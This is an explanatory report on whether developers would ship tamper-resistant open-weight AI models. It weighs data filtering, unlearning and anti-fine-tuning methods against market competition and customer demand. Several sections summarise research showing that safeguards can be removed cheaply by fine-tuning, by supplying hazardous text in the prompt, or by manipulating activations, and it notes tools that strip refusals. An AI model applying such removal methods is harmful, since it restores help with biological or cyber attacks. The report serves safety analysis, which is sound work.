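# Would anyone ship a tamper-resistant open AI model while unprotected rivals are free?

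## What is a tamper-resistant open model, and what does it compete with?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Companies in China, the United States and Europe give such models away, and the best of them come close to the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell. But anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards the developer built in to stop the model from helping with serious harm, such as making a biological weapon. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive such tampering. A tamper-resistant open model is an open-weight model with safeguards of this kind, and very few exist so far.

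A tamper-resistant open model restricts its users, while the alternatives are free to download and most have safeguards that a skilled user can remove cheaply, so it is not obvious who would want one.

### Weights, and what a download allows

A language model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Large models have hundreds of billions of them, and a few have trillions. Developers set these numbers in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text. Most of its core knowledge comes from this stage, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). In the second, which is much shorter, the model learns to follow instructions, hold a conversation and decline certain requests.

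The weights of a closed model such as Claude or ChatGPT stay on the company's servers, and customers use the model over the internet. Customers can get a copy of an open-weight model, so a hospital can run it on machines with no internet connection. Other companies can also rent out access to it. *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison of open-weight models by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, lists nearly twenty hosts for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the flagship of the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and more than 25 for the leading DeepSeek model. Outside hosts can also help a developer meet demand. When Moonshot launched the earlier Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded its computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscriptions within three days. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* pointed out that publishing the weights would let other organisations run the model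 themselves.

The most important alteration here is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change what it knows or does. A law firm might fine-tune a downloaded model on a few thousand of its own contracts so that it drafts in the firm's style. An altered version of a released model is called a derivative model, and its maker often publishes it too. For example, someone might retrain Alibaba's Qwen to write better Polish and upload the result under a new name.

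### Why refusals do not survive the download

A safeguard is any property built into a model to stop it from helping with serious harm. A common example is refusing to tell a user how to make a nerve agent. Developers produce this behaviour through refusal training, in which they show the model such requests and reward it for refusing.

Refusal is one of several safeguards on a closed model. The company can also filter inputs and outputs, check who its customers are, watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, then reverted to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot recall downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which by Casper and colleagues' count was drawing over 3 million downloads a month.

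Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the outer layers of protection, such as filters. The remaining safeguard is refusal training, which mainly changes what the model outputs and leaves the knowledge from pretraining in place. Fine-tuning can reverse that change just as easily. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which even benign fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe when released. Most people who want a model without safeguards don't need to retrain one, because they can download any of the thousands of derivative text models that others have fine-tuned specifically to disable them.

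A tamper-resistant safeguard is meant to stay effective after someone retrains or edits the downloaded model. For example, if a model never learned how to grow a dangerous pathogen, someone who trains away its refusals gets a model that will try to answer but lacks the knowledge to help.

Tamper resistance is a matter of degree. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make harmful retraining onerous by increasing the computing, data and expertise it requires. A safeguard that takes a specialist team several months to remove, rather than an afternoon, will still fail eventually, but it keeps out nearly everyone who lacks such a team.

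### Two kinds of protection, and who pays for each

One way to protect an open model is to make sure it lacks a narrow area of hazardous knowledge. Developers can do this through pretraining data filtering or unlearning. Pretraining data filtering removes hazardous material, such as papers on making viruses more transmissible, from the training data so that the model never learns it. Unlearning trains a finished model to lose a chosen area of knowledge. For example, a developer might train a model that correctly answers questions about those viruses until it does no better than guessing.

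In principle, unlearning and filtering both leave a model without the targeted knowledge. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *International AI Safety Report* that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning, whereas filtering looks more robust. A likely reason is that knowledge is very hard to remove once a model has absorbed it, so unlearning may only suppress it, whereas an attacker has to teach a filtered model the material from scratch. Filtering can also fail (one attempt on gpt-oss proved ineffective), and it seems to work better on whole scientific domains than on niche topics.

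The other way is to make the model resist retraining in general. The developer alters the training process so that later fine-tuning fails, or takes far more effort, whatever the hazardous subject. This might protect simple tendencies, such as a habit of refusing or of avoiding abusive language. Filtering does little for these because they don't come from a particular set of documents that could be left out. Casper and colleagues treat tamper-resistant training as an additional defence on top of careful choice of data, which seems right while both remain immature.

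Removing knowledge from a model affects customers very differently from making the model generally resistant to tampering. Removed knowledge hurts customers who work close to the hazard, such as a vaccine laboratory whose assistant may know too little virology. Filters can also remove harmless material. One multi-stage filter that Casper and colleagues describe discarded many benign documents along with the dangerous ones. In some fields, no filter may be able to separate useful skills from dangerous ones. Computer security is the standard worry, because people who defend networks need to know how others break into them. Bengio and colleagues note that strong coding ability is highly valuable to legitimate users and also helps attackers. But a bank that wants a customer-service assistant loses almost nothing if the model knows no virology, and it can still fine-tune the model as it likes.

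General resistance to retraining burdens a different customer, the one who fine-tunes. The law firm training on its contracts and the attacker training on hazardous documents perform the same operation on different data, so a method that blocks the operation blocks both. A method that blocked only harmful retraining would spare the law firm, but its designers would have to build that distinction into the weights in advance, in a file that the attacker then controls completely. A buyer who runs the model unmodified would never notice the resistance. A developer who advertises a model as "protected" therefore tells customers very little unless it specifies which protection it means.

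### The competition in late 2026

The table gives scores on version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index as of 22 November 2026. The firm Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself. *AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026) describes version 5.0 as nine evaluations, mostly on English text, in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability.

| Model | Developer | Parameters (total) | Index score |
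|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 2.8 trillion | 46 |
| Hy4 | Tencent, China | 774 billion | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | 552 billion | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 753 billion | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines, US | 594 billion | 31 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi, China | 1 trillion | 30 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 1.1 trillion | 26 |
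| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba, China | 27 billion | 20 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, US | 816 billion (Meta's figure) | none listed |

The Qwen model in the table is a small one. Alibaba's large Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, is scored on a separate scale, the Progress Index, in Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich großer KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (>150B)*. In mid-November it scored 318, against 341 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. For Muse Spark Open, the table gives Meta's own claim instead of a score, taken from the title of *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The claim had some outside support at the time. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) called the model the strongest American open model "by quite some margin", and added that without it and one other new American release, more than twenty Chinese open models would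 have outranked the best Western one.

Artificial Analysis changed its set of tests between August and November, so scores from those two months are not comparable. In August, its *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) gave Kimi K3 a score of 57. Kimi K3's successor scored eleven points lower in November, but that difference is not evidence of a decline.

Several models score close together below Kimi. If DeepSeek added a protection that lowered its model's score from 33 to 29, the model would fall behind GLM-5.3, Inkling 2 Small and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which are all free. None of the index's nine evaluations tests whether a safeguard survives retraining, so a developer earns no points for adding one that does. Half of the index covers coding and science, where removing knowledge from a model is most likely to lower its score.

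Some competing open models also have protections, according to their developers. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports Moonshot's claim that it cut hacking data from the model's training before releasing the weights. By the company's figures, the final model solves 81% of a hard set of security problems, against 90.5% for a version without the restriction, which suggests that most of the skill remains. Meta wrote in a blog post that it had built "strong safeguards" into Muse Spark Open, according to ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026), but it is unclear from that wording whether they would survive a round of fine-tuning.

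Kimi K3.1 Pro and the first Inkling both have licences that let customers retrain them, a freedom that a protected release with general resistance would have to take away. Kimi K3.1 Pro comes under Moonshot's own licence, which Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes. It permits anyone to use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model, but a company that sells access to it and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. A product with over 100 million monthly users, or over $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Thinking Machines released the first Inkling in July under Apache 2.0, as the investor Tunguz noted. That standard open-source licence allows commercial use and modification without any such threshold.

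### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models also compete with closed ones, and the gap between them has shrunk. Casper and colleagues put the lag at 6 to 12 months, citing among others a 2024 estimate by Cottier of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues put it at less than a year. More recently, the blogger yaroslavvb found a much shorter lag in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which counts the months between each open model that beat all earlier open ones and the first closed model with the same Intelligence Index score. By this measure, the gap peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and was between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026.

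The blogger's figure deserves some caution because it rests on a single index, and two models with equal test scores may not be equally useful at work. Still, its direction agrees with other evidence. In the August edition of the index, Kimi K3 scored four points below the best closed model. In Moonshot's own tests, K3.1 Pro came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding benchmark, 65.7% against 66.4%, but a developer's tests of its own product are weak evidence.

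The lag affects safety through marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. If three free models can already write convincing phishing emails, a fourth adds almost no risk, but the first free model that could guide a novice through growing a pathogen would add a great deal. Protecting a model reduces risk only to the extent that attackers have no equally good alternative. When open models follow closed ones by a few months and each other by weeks, attackers may soon have one.

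### What the commercial question consists of

How much a buyer gives up by choosing a protected open model depends on the kind of protection and the buyer's work, and for many buyers it could be close to nothing. But the developer still needs a reason to ship one. It has to fund the research and filtering and may lose points on the index, while the benefit goes largely to people who are spared an attack and don't pay the developer for it. The reason could be customers who prefer a safer product, protection from lawsuits, or conviction.

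A protected model could sell well and still prevent no misuse, because the people it was meant to stop download something else. If attackers can always switch to an equally capable unprotected model, preventing misuse requires an agreement among developers or a law. But a developer whose open model is well ahead of the rest can make a difference alone for as long as the lead lasts. Kimi K3.1 Pro had such a lead in November 2026, when it was eleven points ahead of the next open model.

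## What does protection cost the model and its users?

Protecting an open model can reduce its general ability, make it harder to fine-tune for legitimate work, and require extra computing during training. Researchers have measured all three effects to some extent for pretraining data filtering, but much less for unlearning and for training that makes a model resist later changes. How long the protection lasts also matters, because even a small sacrifice is wasted if the safeguard fails within hours.

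### How a filter works

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained a set of language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without material close to biological weapons. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion from a mixture with more science and more worked instructions.

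The filter has two stages. The first is a simple text search for 6,178 terms that another language model extracted from papers on hazardous topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the web documents, stay in the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples estimates whether each remaining document contains hazardous material.

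In a test set that included ordinary web pages, the keyword list flagged 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The list's terms include "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells" and "Taq DNA polymerase", an enzyme that genetics laboratories use every day.

O'Brien and colleagues concentrated on two versions of the filter. The strong filter removes every document flagged by the keyword list, which comes to 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage. The weak filter is identical in the main stage, but in the final stage it keeps flagged documents that the classifier rates as harmless, so it removes only 4.96%.

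### What the filtered models lost

The team tested whether the models still lacked dangerous knowledge by using a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to bioweapons, such as virus engineering. The questions are harmless but serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The team discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a harder version that hides the options and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

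| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard questions, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazard questions, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

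With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Across the four general tests, the strong filter lowered the average from 56.05% to 55.53%, and the weak filter raised it to 57.88%. Nearly all of that rise comes from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Removing biology papers is unlikely to improve that skill, so differences of a point or two between these models probably mean little.

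Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar result on Anthropic's own models. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, they removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The part of the model's score above chance on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, and they reported that the model kept its beneficial capabilities. By the same calculation, the filters in *Deep Ignorance* cut the above-chance score on the multiple-choice questions by 42% and 50%, although the two teams used different tests.

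For a seller, the main gap in this evidence is that none of the four general tests covers programming or long office tasks, which count heavily in the rankings that open models compete on. The models in *Deep Ignorance* also never had the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. So a loss of half a point on these tests doesn't show that a developer would lose half a point on the Artificial Analysis index.

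### What filtering adds to the training bill

Building and running the full two-stage filter took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. Using only the keyword list in the main stage took 0.61%. The share should fall for bigger models, because the filter reads each document once regardless of the model's size. Even at 0.83%, a developer with a $50 million training run would spend about $400,000 on filtering.

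These percentages count arithmetic operations, and the overhead is larger when measured in rented chip time. Filtering used 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about a day and a half, or about 2,900 chip-hours. Training one model took about 15,600, so filtering added about 18% to the chip time for one model. Keyword matching runs on ordinary processors, so the H100s presumably sat idle for part of the run, and a developer with good engineers could probably filter with much less chip time. A developer can also use one filtered dataset for several models.

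Neither figure includes expert labour. The filter's criteria for what to remove came from an existing collection of papers, WMDP, whose makers reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and test questions. A developer who wanted to filter for another hazard might have to pay for a similar collection. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may not discover that a filter is bad until the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch.

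### How long a filter holds

O'Brien and colleagues next attacked their own models by retraining them on the missing subject. They trained on 24,453 papers (about 305 million tokens) for up to 10,000 steps, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models protected with the best methods applied after pretraining.

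But the authors concede that this isn't much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more for little more money. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in rented computing.

That estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues already had the WMDP papers, and they think assembling a collection of similar quality might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Truly dangerous material may be even harder to collect. So the strength of a filter may depend mostly on how scarce the removed knowledge is outside the model. Researchers don't yet understand how good an attacker's data has to be.

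The study by Maiwald and colleagues, a joint project of AISI, Oxford, the biosecurity group SecureBio and others, shows what happens when the data is easy to get. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids as ordinary language models learn from text, and biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will change a protein. Developers usually publish the models' weights. The team trained such models from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with different sets of viral proteins removed from the training data. The widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the entries.

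Filtering mainly affected predictions about viral proteins. The team compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The largest filtered model scored about 0.12 lower than its unfiltered counterpart on viral proteins and almost the same on other proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, scores on viral proteins rose only 36% as much with filtering as without it, while scores on other proteins rose 99% as much.

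Most of the effect, though, was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for the influenza family barely changed.

The team then retrained the filtered models on the missing sequences, which are public. This restored almost all the lost performance and took at most 20 hours on one H100 chip, or $79, even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. They conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard here and that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary.

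Evo 2 is a genome model whose developers left dangerous pathogens out of its training data. Scale, a company that supplies AI training data, studied the model with Princeton University and others. They found that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's inner layers and that common techniques can recover it.

### Supplying the missing text

An attacker may not need to retrain a filtered model, because the model can still use hazardous text included in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the summary was included.

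One could object that a model adds little if it only repeats a paper the user already has. O'Brien and colleagues make roughly this point about search tools, which people can use without a model. Human experts are also better than novices at finding and using technical sources, and the same may hold for language models. If so, a model without the relevant knowledge would help an attacker less than a knowledgeable one, even with a search engine. Casper and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

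This weakness is convenient for legitimate customers. A vaccine company can connect a filtered model to its own library and get useful answers about papers the model wasn't trained on.

### Protecting a model after pretraining

Unlearning avoids the cost of training a model again from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filters with a technique called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous material. Before any tampering, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering and had a similarly small effect on general ability. It also stopped models from using hazardous text that the researchers supplied, which filtering cannot do. But no defence they tried, including the two together, held up when they retrained the model and then supplied hazardous text.

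Circuit breaking had a worse problem for customers. Its effect quickly wore off when the team fine-tuned the protected models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons, while the filtered models gained no weapons knowledge. A company that fine-tunes a circuit-broken model on its own documents may therefore remove the protection without meaning to. If it publishes the result, others can download a model that is still labeled as protected but no longer is.

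Some methods try to train a model to withstand harmful fine-tuning. Their inventors often report that the model withstands training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack the same kinds of models, the best ones last only several hundred steps. The methods that resist fine-tuning better tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

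*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used one set of attacks to measure both the protection and what the model loses for it. It subjected 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five defended versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to nine kinds of tampering. For each model and attack, it searched over 40 settings for the most damaging one. It scored the results from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam.

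Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended Llama reached 0.88. By this worst-case measure, the defended version that did best used TAR, a 2024 method that simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model to withstand them. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model's MMLU-Pro score was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

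Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models. Two of the defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09. That is about what a model would score by guessing, since most questions have ten options. These models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness after malicious attacks. Four of the other defences made almost no difference on two of the three models.

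The team also tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples in the data. After some tuning, a defence called Booster lowered the harmfulness score of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, no tuned defence kept the score below 0.82. Training of this kind might therefore protect a careless customer whose data contains a few harmful examples, though it does little against a determined attacker.

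Hossain and colleagues studied only defences that make a model refuse, so none of this covers filtering. Other researchers could use the same toolkit to test filtered models.

### Can customers still fine-tune a protected model?

Limited direct evidence suggests that users can still fine-tune protected models for harmless purposes, although a method that blocks retraining would be expected to hinder, for example, a law firm that wants to fine-tune a model on its contracts. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), the paper that introduced TAR, describes fine-tuning protected 8-billion-parameter models on economics texts and concludes that they could still learn from harmless data.

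That test is now two years old, and it covered economics, a subject far from biological weapons. It is weak evidence about a pharmaceutical company, whose data looks much more like an attacker's. The model may also have stayed adaptable because TAR is weak. TAR turned out to offer limited resistance to harmful fine-tuning, so it would not be expected to resist harmless fine-tuning much either. A method that stopped attackers might make fine-tuning much harder for the law firm. It is reasonable to infer that a method that works would make a model less adaptable, but nobody has measured this yet.

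The extra compute needed to train with these methods is also unclear. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because they found it compute-intensive and delicate, but they did not say how much compute it needs.

Filtering should not interfere with fine-tuning, since it changes only the training data. Maiwald and colleagues tested the hardest case, in which customers fine-tune for the filtered field itself, by fine-tuning the largest protein models on laboratory measurements of viral and other proteins. The filtered model improved but ended 0.063 below the unfiltered one on viral proteins. When the fine-tuning data contained no viral proteins, the gap was 0.091. A virologist would thus start with a weaker model and recover part of the loss through ordinary fine-tuning. That helps the virologist, but it also means that some of the removed ability comes back without any of the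 removed data.

### Attacks that leave the weights alone

Most research on tamper resistance has concentrated on retraining, which may have made the defences look stronger than they are. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests attacks that need fewer resources than retraining and change a model's instructions or its internal activity while it runs. It covers three small models: an ordinary Qwen model, one whose developers had built safety into pretraining, and a Llama model designed to break down under harmful retraining. The attacks substantially increased harmful responses, even with safeguards meant to withstand fine-tuning.

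*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, also from ICML, reports a similar experiment in which two simple attacks raised the success rate against defended open models from under 10% to between 16% and 97%, depending on the defence and the test. The lower figures suggest that some defences still gave useful protection, but a buyer would need to know which ones.

These attacks mostly work by getting a model to stop refusing, so they should be less effective where the model lacks the knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* partly supports this. After O'Brien and colleagues manipulated the internal activity of their filtered models, the models still did badly on the hazard questions when the answer options were hidden, but surprisingly well when they could see the options, possibly because they had learned tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

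### Which customers would notice?

None of these measurements comes from a model at the commercial frontier. The defended models that O'Brien, Hossain, Maiwald and their colleagues tested had at most 8 billion parameters, while the leading open models have hundreds of billions or more. Evidence from commercial releases is sparse and rather discouraging. Filtering did little in OpenAI's gpt-oss, and by Moonshot's own figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking skill after the company removed the relevant data. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering but gave no precise details of what they had removed or how well it had worked.

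It is also unclear how model size affects the results. In the protein models, the filter had a larger effect and was harder to undo as scale increased. But larger models learn more from each example, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether such models need more extensive filtering.

With that caution, the results fit the expectation that a vaccine laboratory would notice the missing biology but a bank never would. An immunologist or a biology teacher might also notice if the developer used a crude keyword list. These customers can supply the missing papers or, if they have the data, retrain the model for perhaps a hundred dollars. The same features that make filtering weak against an attacker with good data let a legitimate specialist work around it at little cost. Filtering out hacking skills would affect far more people, including programmers.

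Customers would notice unlearning even less, at least with the better methods, but ordinary fine-tuning can remove it.

A model that resists retraining is much harder to sell. In principle, the resistance should affect only customers who adapt models, though the seller could lose all of them if it works. But the methods that Hossain and colleagues tested can also make the model worse for customers who never change its weights. A bank that runs the model unmodified would notice a drop in its score on a general exam from 0.45 to 0.18.

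## Do customers want models they can change without limits?

Most organisations that choose open models seem to want lower bills and control over their own data. A smaller group retrains the models, and some companies in that group sell the retrained models as products. Nobody appears to have surveyed buyers about tamper resistance itself, so their views on it have to be inferred from why they choose open models and what they do with them.

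### Why organisations choose open models

In May 2026 the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications. The survey was for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open-source software. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that among developers who chose open models, 30% gave lower cost as the main reason and 28% gave privacy.

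According to Mozilla's own summary, buyers also gave priority to licensing terms (31%) and ownership (26%). A SlashData analyst took this as a shift toward "control and flexibility over raw capability". That shift seems to count against any protection that restricts what customers can change, but a customer can also want ownership simply so that no supplier can take the model away. Shrivastava recounts that in June 2026 two of Anthropic's models became unavailable for about 20 days after a US export-control order, and the companies that relied on them could do nothing about it. A downloaded model would have kept running, with or without a tamper-resistant safeguard.

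Cost is also the main concern at large companies. In September 2026, the research arm of Capgemini, a consulting firm that helps companies adopt AI, surveyed 500 executives at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Of the 259 asked about their choice of models, 58% expected to use more open-weight models, according to EconoTimes' *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use* (2026). In the full survey, 59% said that AI spending had run well above budget or expectations. Marchandon's *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills* reports that Capgemini put the average price of open-weight tokens 87% below that of closed ones. Half of the respondents would still keep closed models for tasks complex enough to justify the price.

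A survey of 100 senior executives at very large companies, by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is less favourable to open models (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*). Over a third of the executives preferred closed models, and that preference had grown steadily since March 2024. One of their reasons was data security, which other buyers give as a reason to choose open models. The executives were not a random sample, and Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI. Mozilla has the opposite interest, so it is reassuring that both surveys show customers mixing models. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 81% of the executives' companies were using or testing at least three model families.

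Records of use and spending rely less than surveys do on what people say, but they vary widely. The payments company Ramp tracks what its customers spend on AI. Of those that buy any AI, 6.1% paid for platforms that serve open models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). The software company Databricks reported a much steeper rise, from 7.3% of enterprise token traffic in July to 30.9% in November, according to Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026). Ramp counts businesses while Databricks counts text, so a few heavy users could account for much of the difference. Both figures also come from vendors and cover only the activity those vendors can see.

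### How many customers retrain, and for what

None of these surveys gives the share of organisations that fine-tune the open models they use. The closest evidence is a remark by Wang and colleagues that large enterprises have moved from fine-tuning to writing better instructions and sending different tasks to different models. Startups, however, frequently deploy open models they have fine-tuned. If that is right, a model that resists all retraining would bother many startups and few large enterprises, but nobody has measured how many in either group.

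The reasons for fine-tuning are clearer. Decagon sells AI customer-service agents, whose conversations have to move quickly. In *Proprietary vs Open AI Models* (2026), Zhang of Decagon explains that this requires small models, which reach the necessary quality "only … through heavy fine-tuning on the exact task". He adds that the leading closed developers don't let customers fine-tune their best models in the way Decagon needs.

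Other companies retrain open models on material that only they have. Forrester's *The market is finally making fine tuned models happen* lists several from the past year. Thomson Reuters trained a model on legal, tax and regulatory content, and the legal AI company Harvey trained one on data from legal experts. The insurer Travelers made a model to support underwriting, Optimizely made several for marketing, and Tech Mahindra tuned one for Hindi. Fierce Network's *How should enterprises and telcos think about open weight AI?* cites the models AT&T has released for telecoms companies as an example of the value of fine-tuning.

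None of this work is related to biological weapons, so a virology filter would not affect it, but general resistance to retraining would prevent it.

The same is true of the best-known products built on Chinese open models. Cursor, a popular tool for programmers, based its coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling*. A coding company might also notice if the developer had removed hacking skills from the base model.

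Thinking Machines' business plan relies on its model being easy to retrain. The company gives away Inkling's weights and sells access to the model through Tinker, its platform for adapting models to particular tasks. It said at launch that Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today", and it expects fine-tuning to help set the model apart. A developer in this position could filter its training data without hurting its sales pitch, but it could hardly publish weights that customers can't adapt.

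### What people build on

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, records which models people download and which ones they use as a base for their own. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models there. By March 2026 people had downloaded them 2.04 billion times, including 942 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen and 476 million of Meta's Llama. DeepSeek and Mistral were far behind, with 128 million and 124 million in January.

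Qwen's lead is even larger among derivative models. In February 2026, Qwen was the base for 69% of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand counted, up from 1% in January 2024. Llama's share had fallen to 11%. They excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that people had only repackaged to run on their own machines. Hugging Face's count is broader and includes compressed copies. By that count, Qwen has more than 151,000 derivatives and gained roughly 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*.

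To attract people who retrain models, the developer of a protected model would therefore have to win them over from Qwen, which they already know and can alter freely. But most of them may use models too small to be the main safety concern. About 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked went to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are much cheaper to run and retrain than the leading models. If fine-tuning follows the same pattern, a developer could make only its largest model tamper-resistant without affecting most fine-tuners. Some fine-tuners, such as Cursor, do use large models, and they may be valuable customers.

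### Why downloads are not customers or revenue

Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files as a download. Software companies often run automated tests that fetch a small model again and again, so one team can generate thousands of downloads. A bank can also download a model once, store it on its own servers and use it for all its staff. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) deals with part of the problem by using internal Hugging Face data with duplicates removed, which it calls more precise than the public figures. Even a perfect count of downloads would not show who used the model.

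A model's downloads can differ widely from its use. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many different models, gave Lambert and Brand data on the ten most-used open models each month. Llama's share of the tokens in this data fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, although it was still second in total downloads in March 2026. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, had 27.2% of the tokens by January but a much smaller share of downloads. Lambert and Brand still find that the two measures broadly agree over time, so downloads are a reasonable guide to popularity but a poor guide to the number of customers.

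Popularity also brings in little money. In September 2026, open-weight models handled 72% of the tokens on OpenRouter but received only 27% of the spending, according to Capgemini's summary. The web-hosting company Vercel found similar shares on its own service (71.5% of tokens and 23% of spending), although it estimated spending from list prices. Developers receive an even smaller share, because customers often pay an outside host to run the model. A developer whose model was downloaded less would therefore lose less revenue than one might expect from these figures, and would mostly lose influence and reputation.

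### The demand for models that never refuse

Some people want open models because they can remove the safeguards. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times article from May 2026, cites the maker of a free tool that removes refusals. He said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release the year before, and that others had downloaded these models 13 million times. These figures are his own, and he has an interest in the tool looking popular. An NPR report carried by WXXI News, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face altered with the same general technique, up from about 600 in 2024.

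The growth is striking, but the total is still small. Thirteen million downloads would be less than 1% of the 2.04 billion that Lambert and Brand tracked for the original models. The average is about 3,700 per altered model, and the count may include as many repeats and automated requests as any other download count. But the people who download altered models could include most of those who intend harm.

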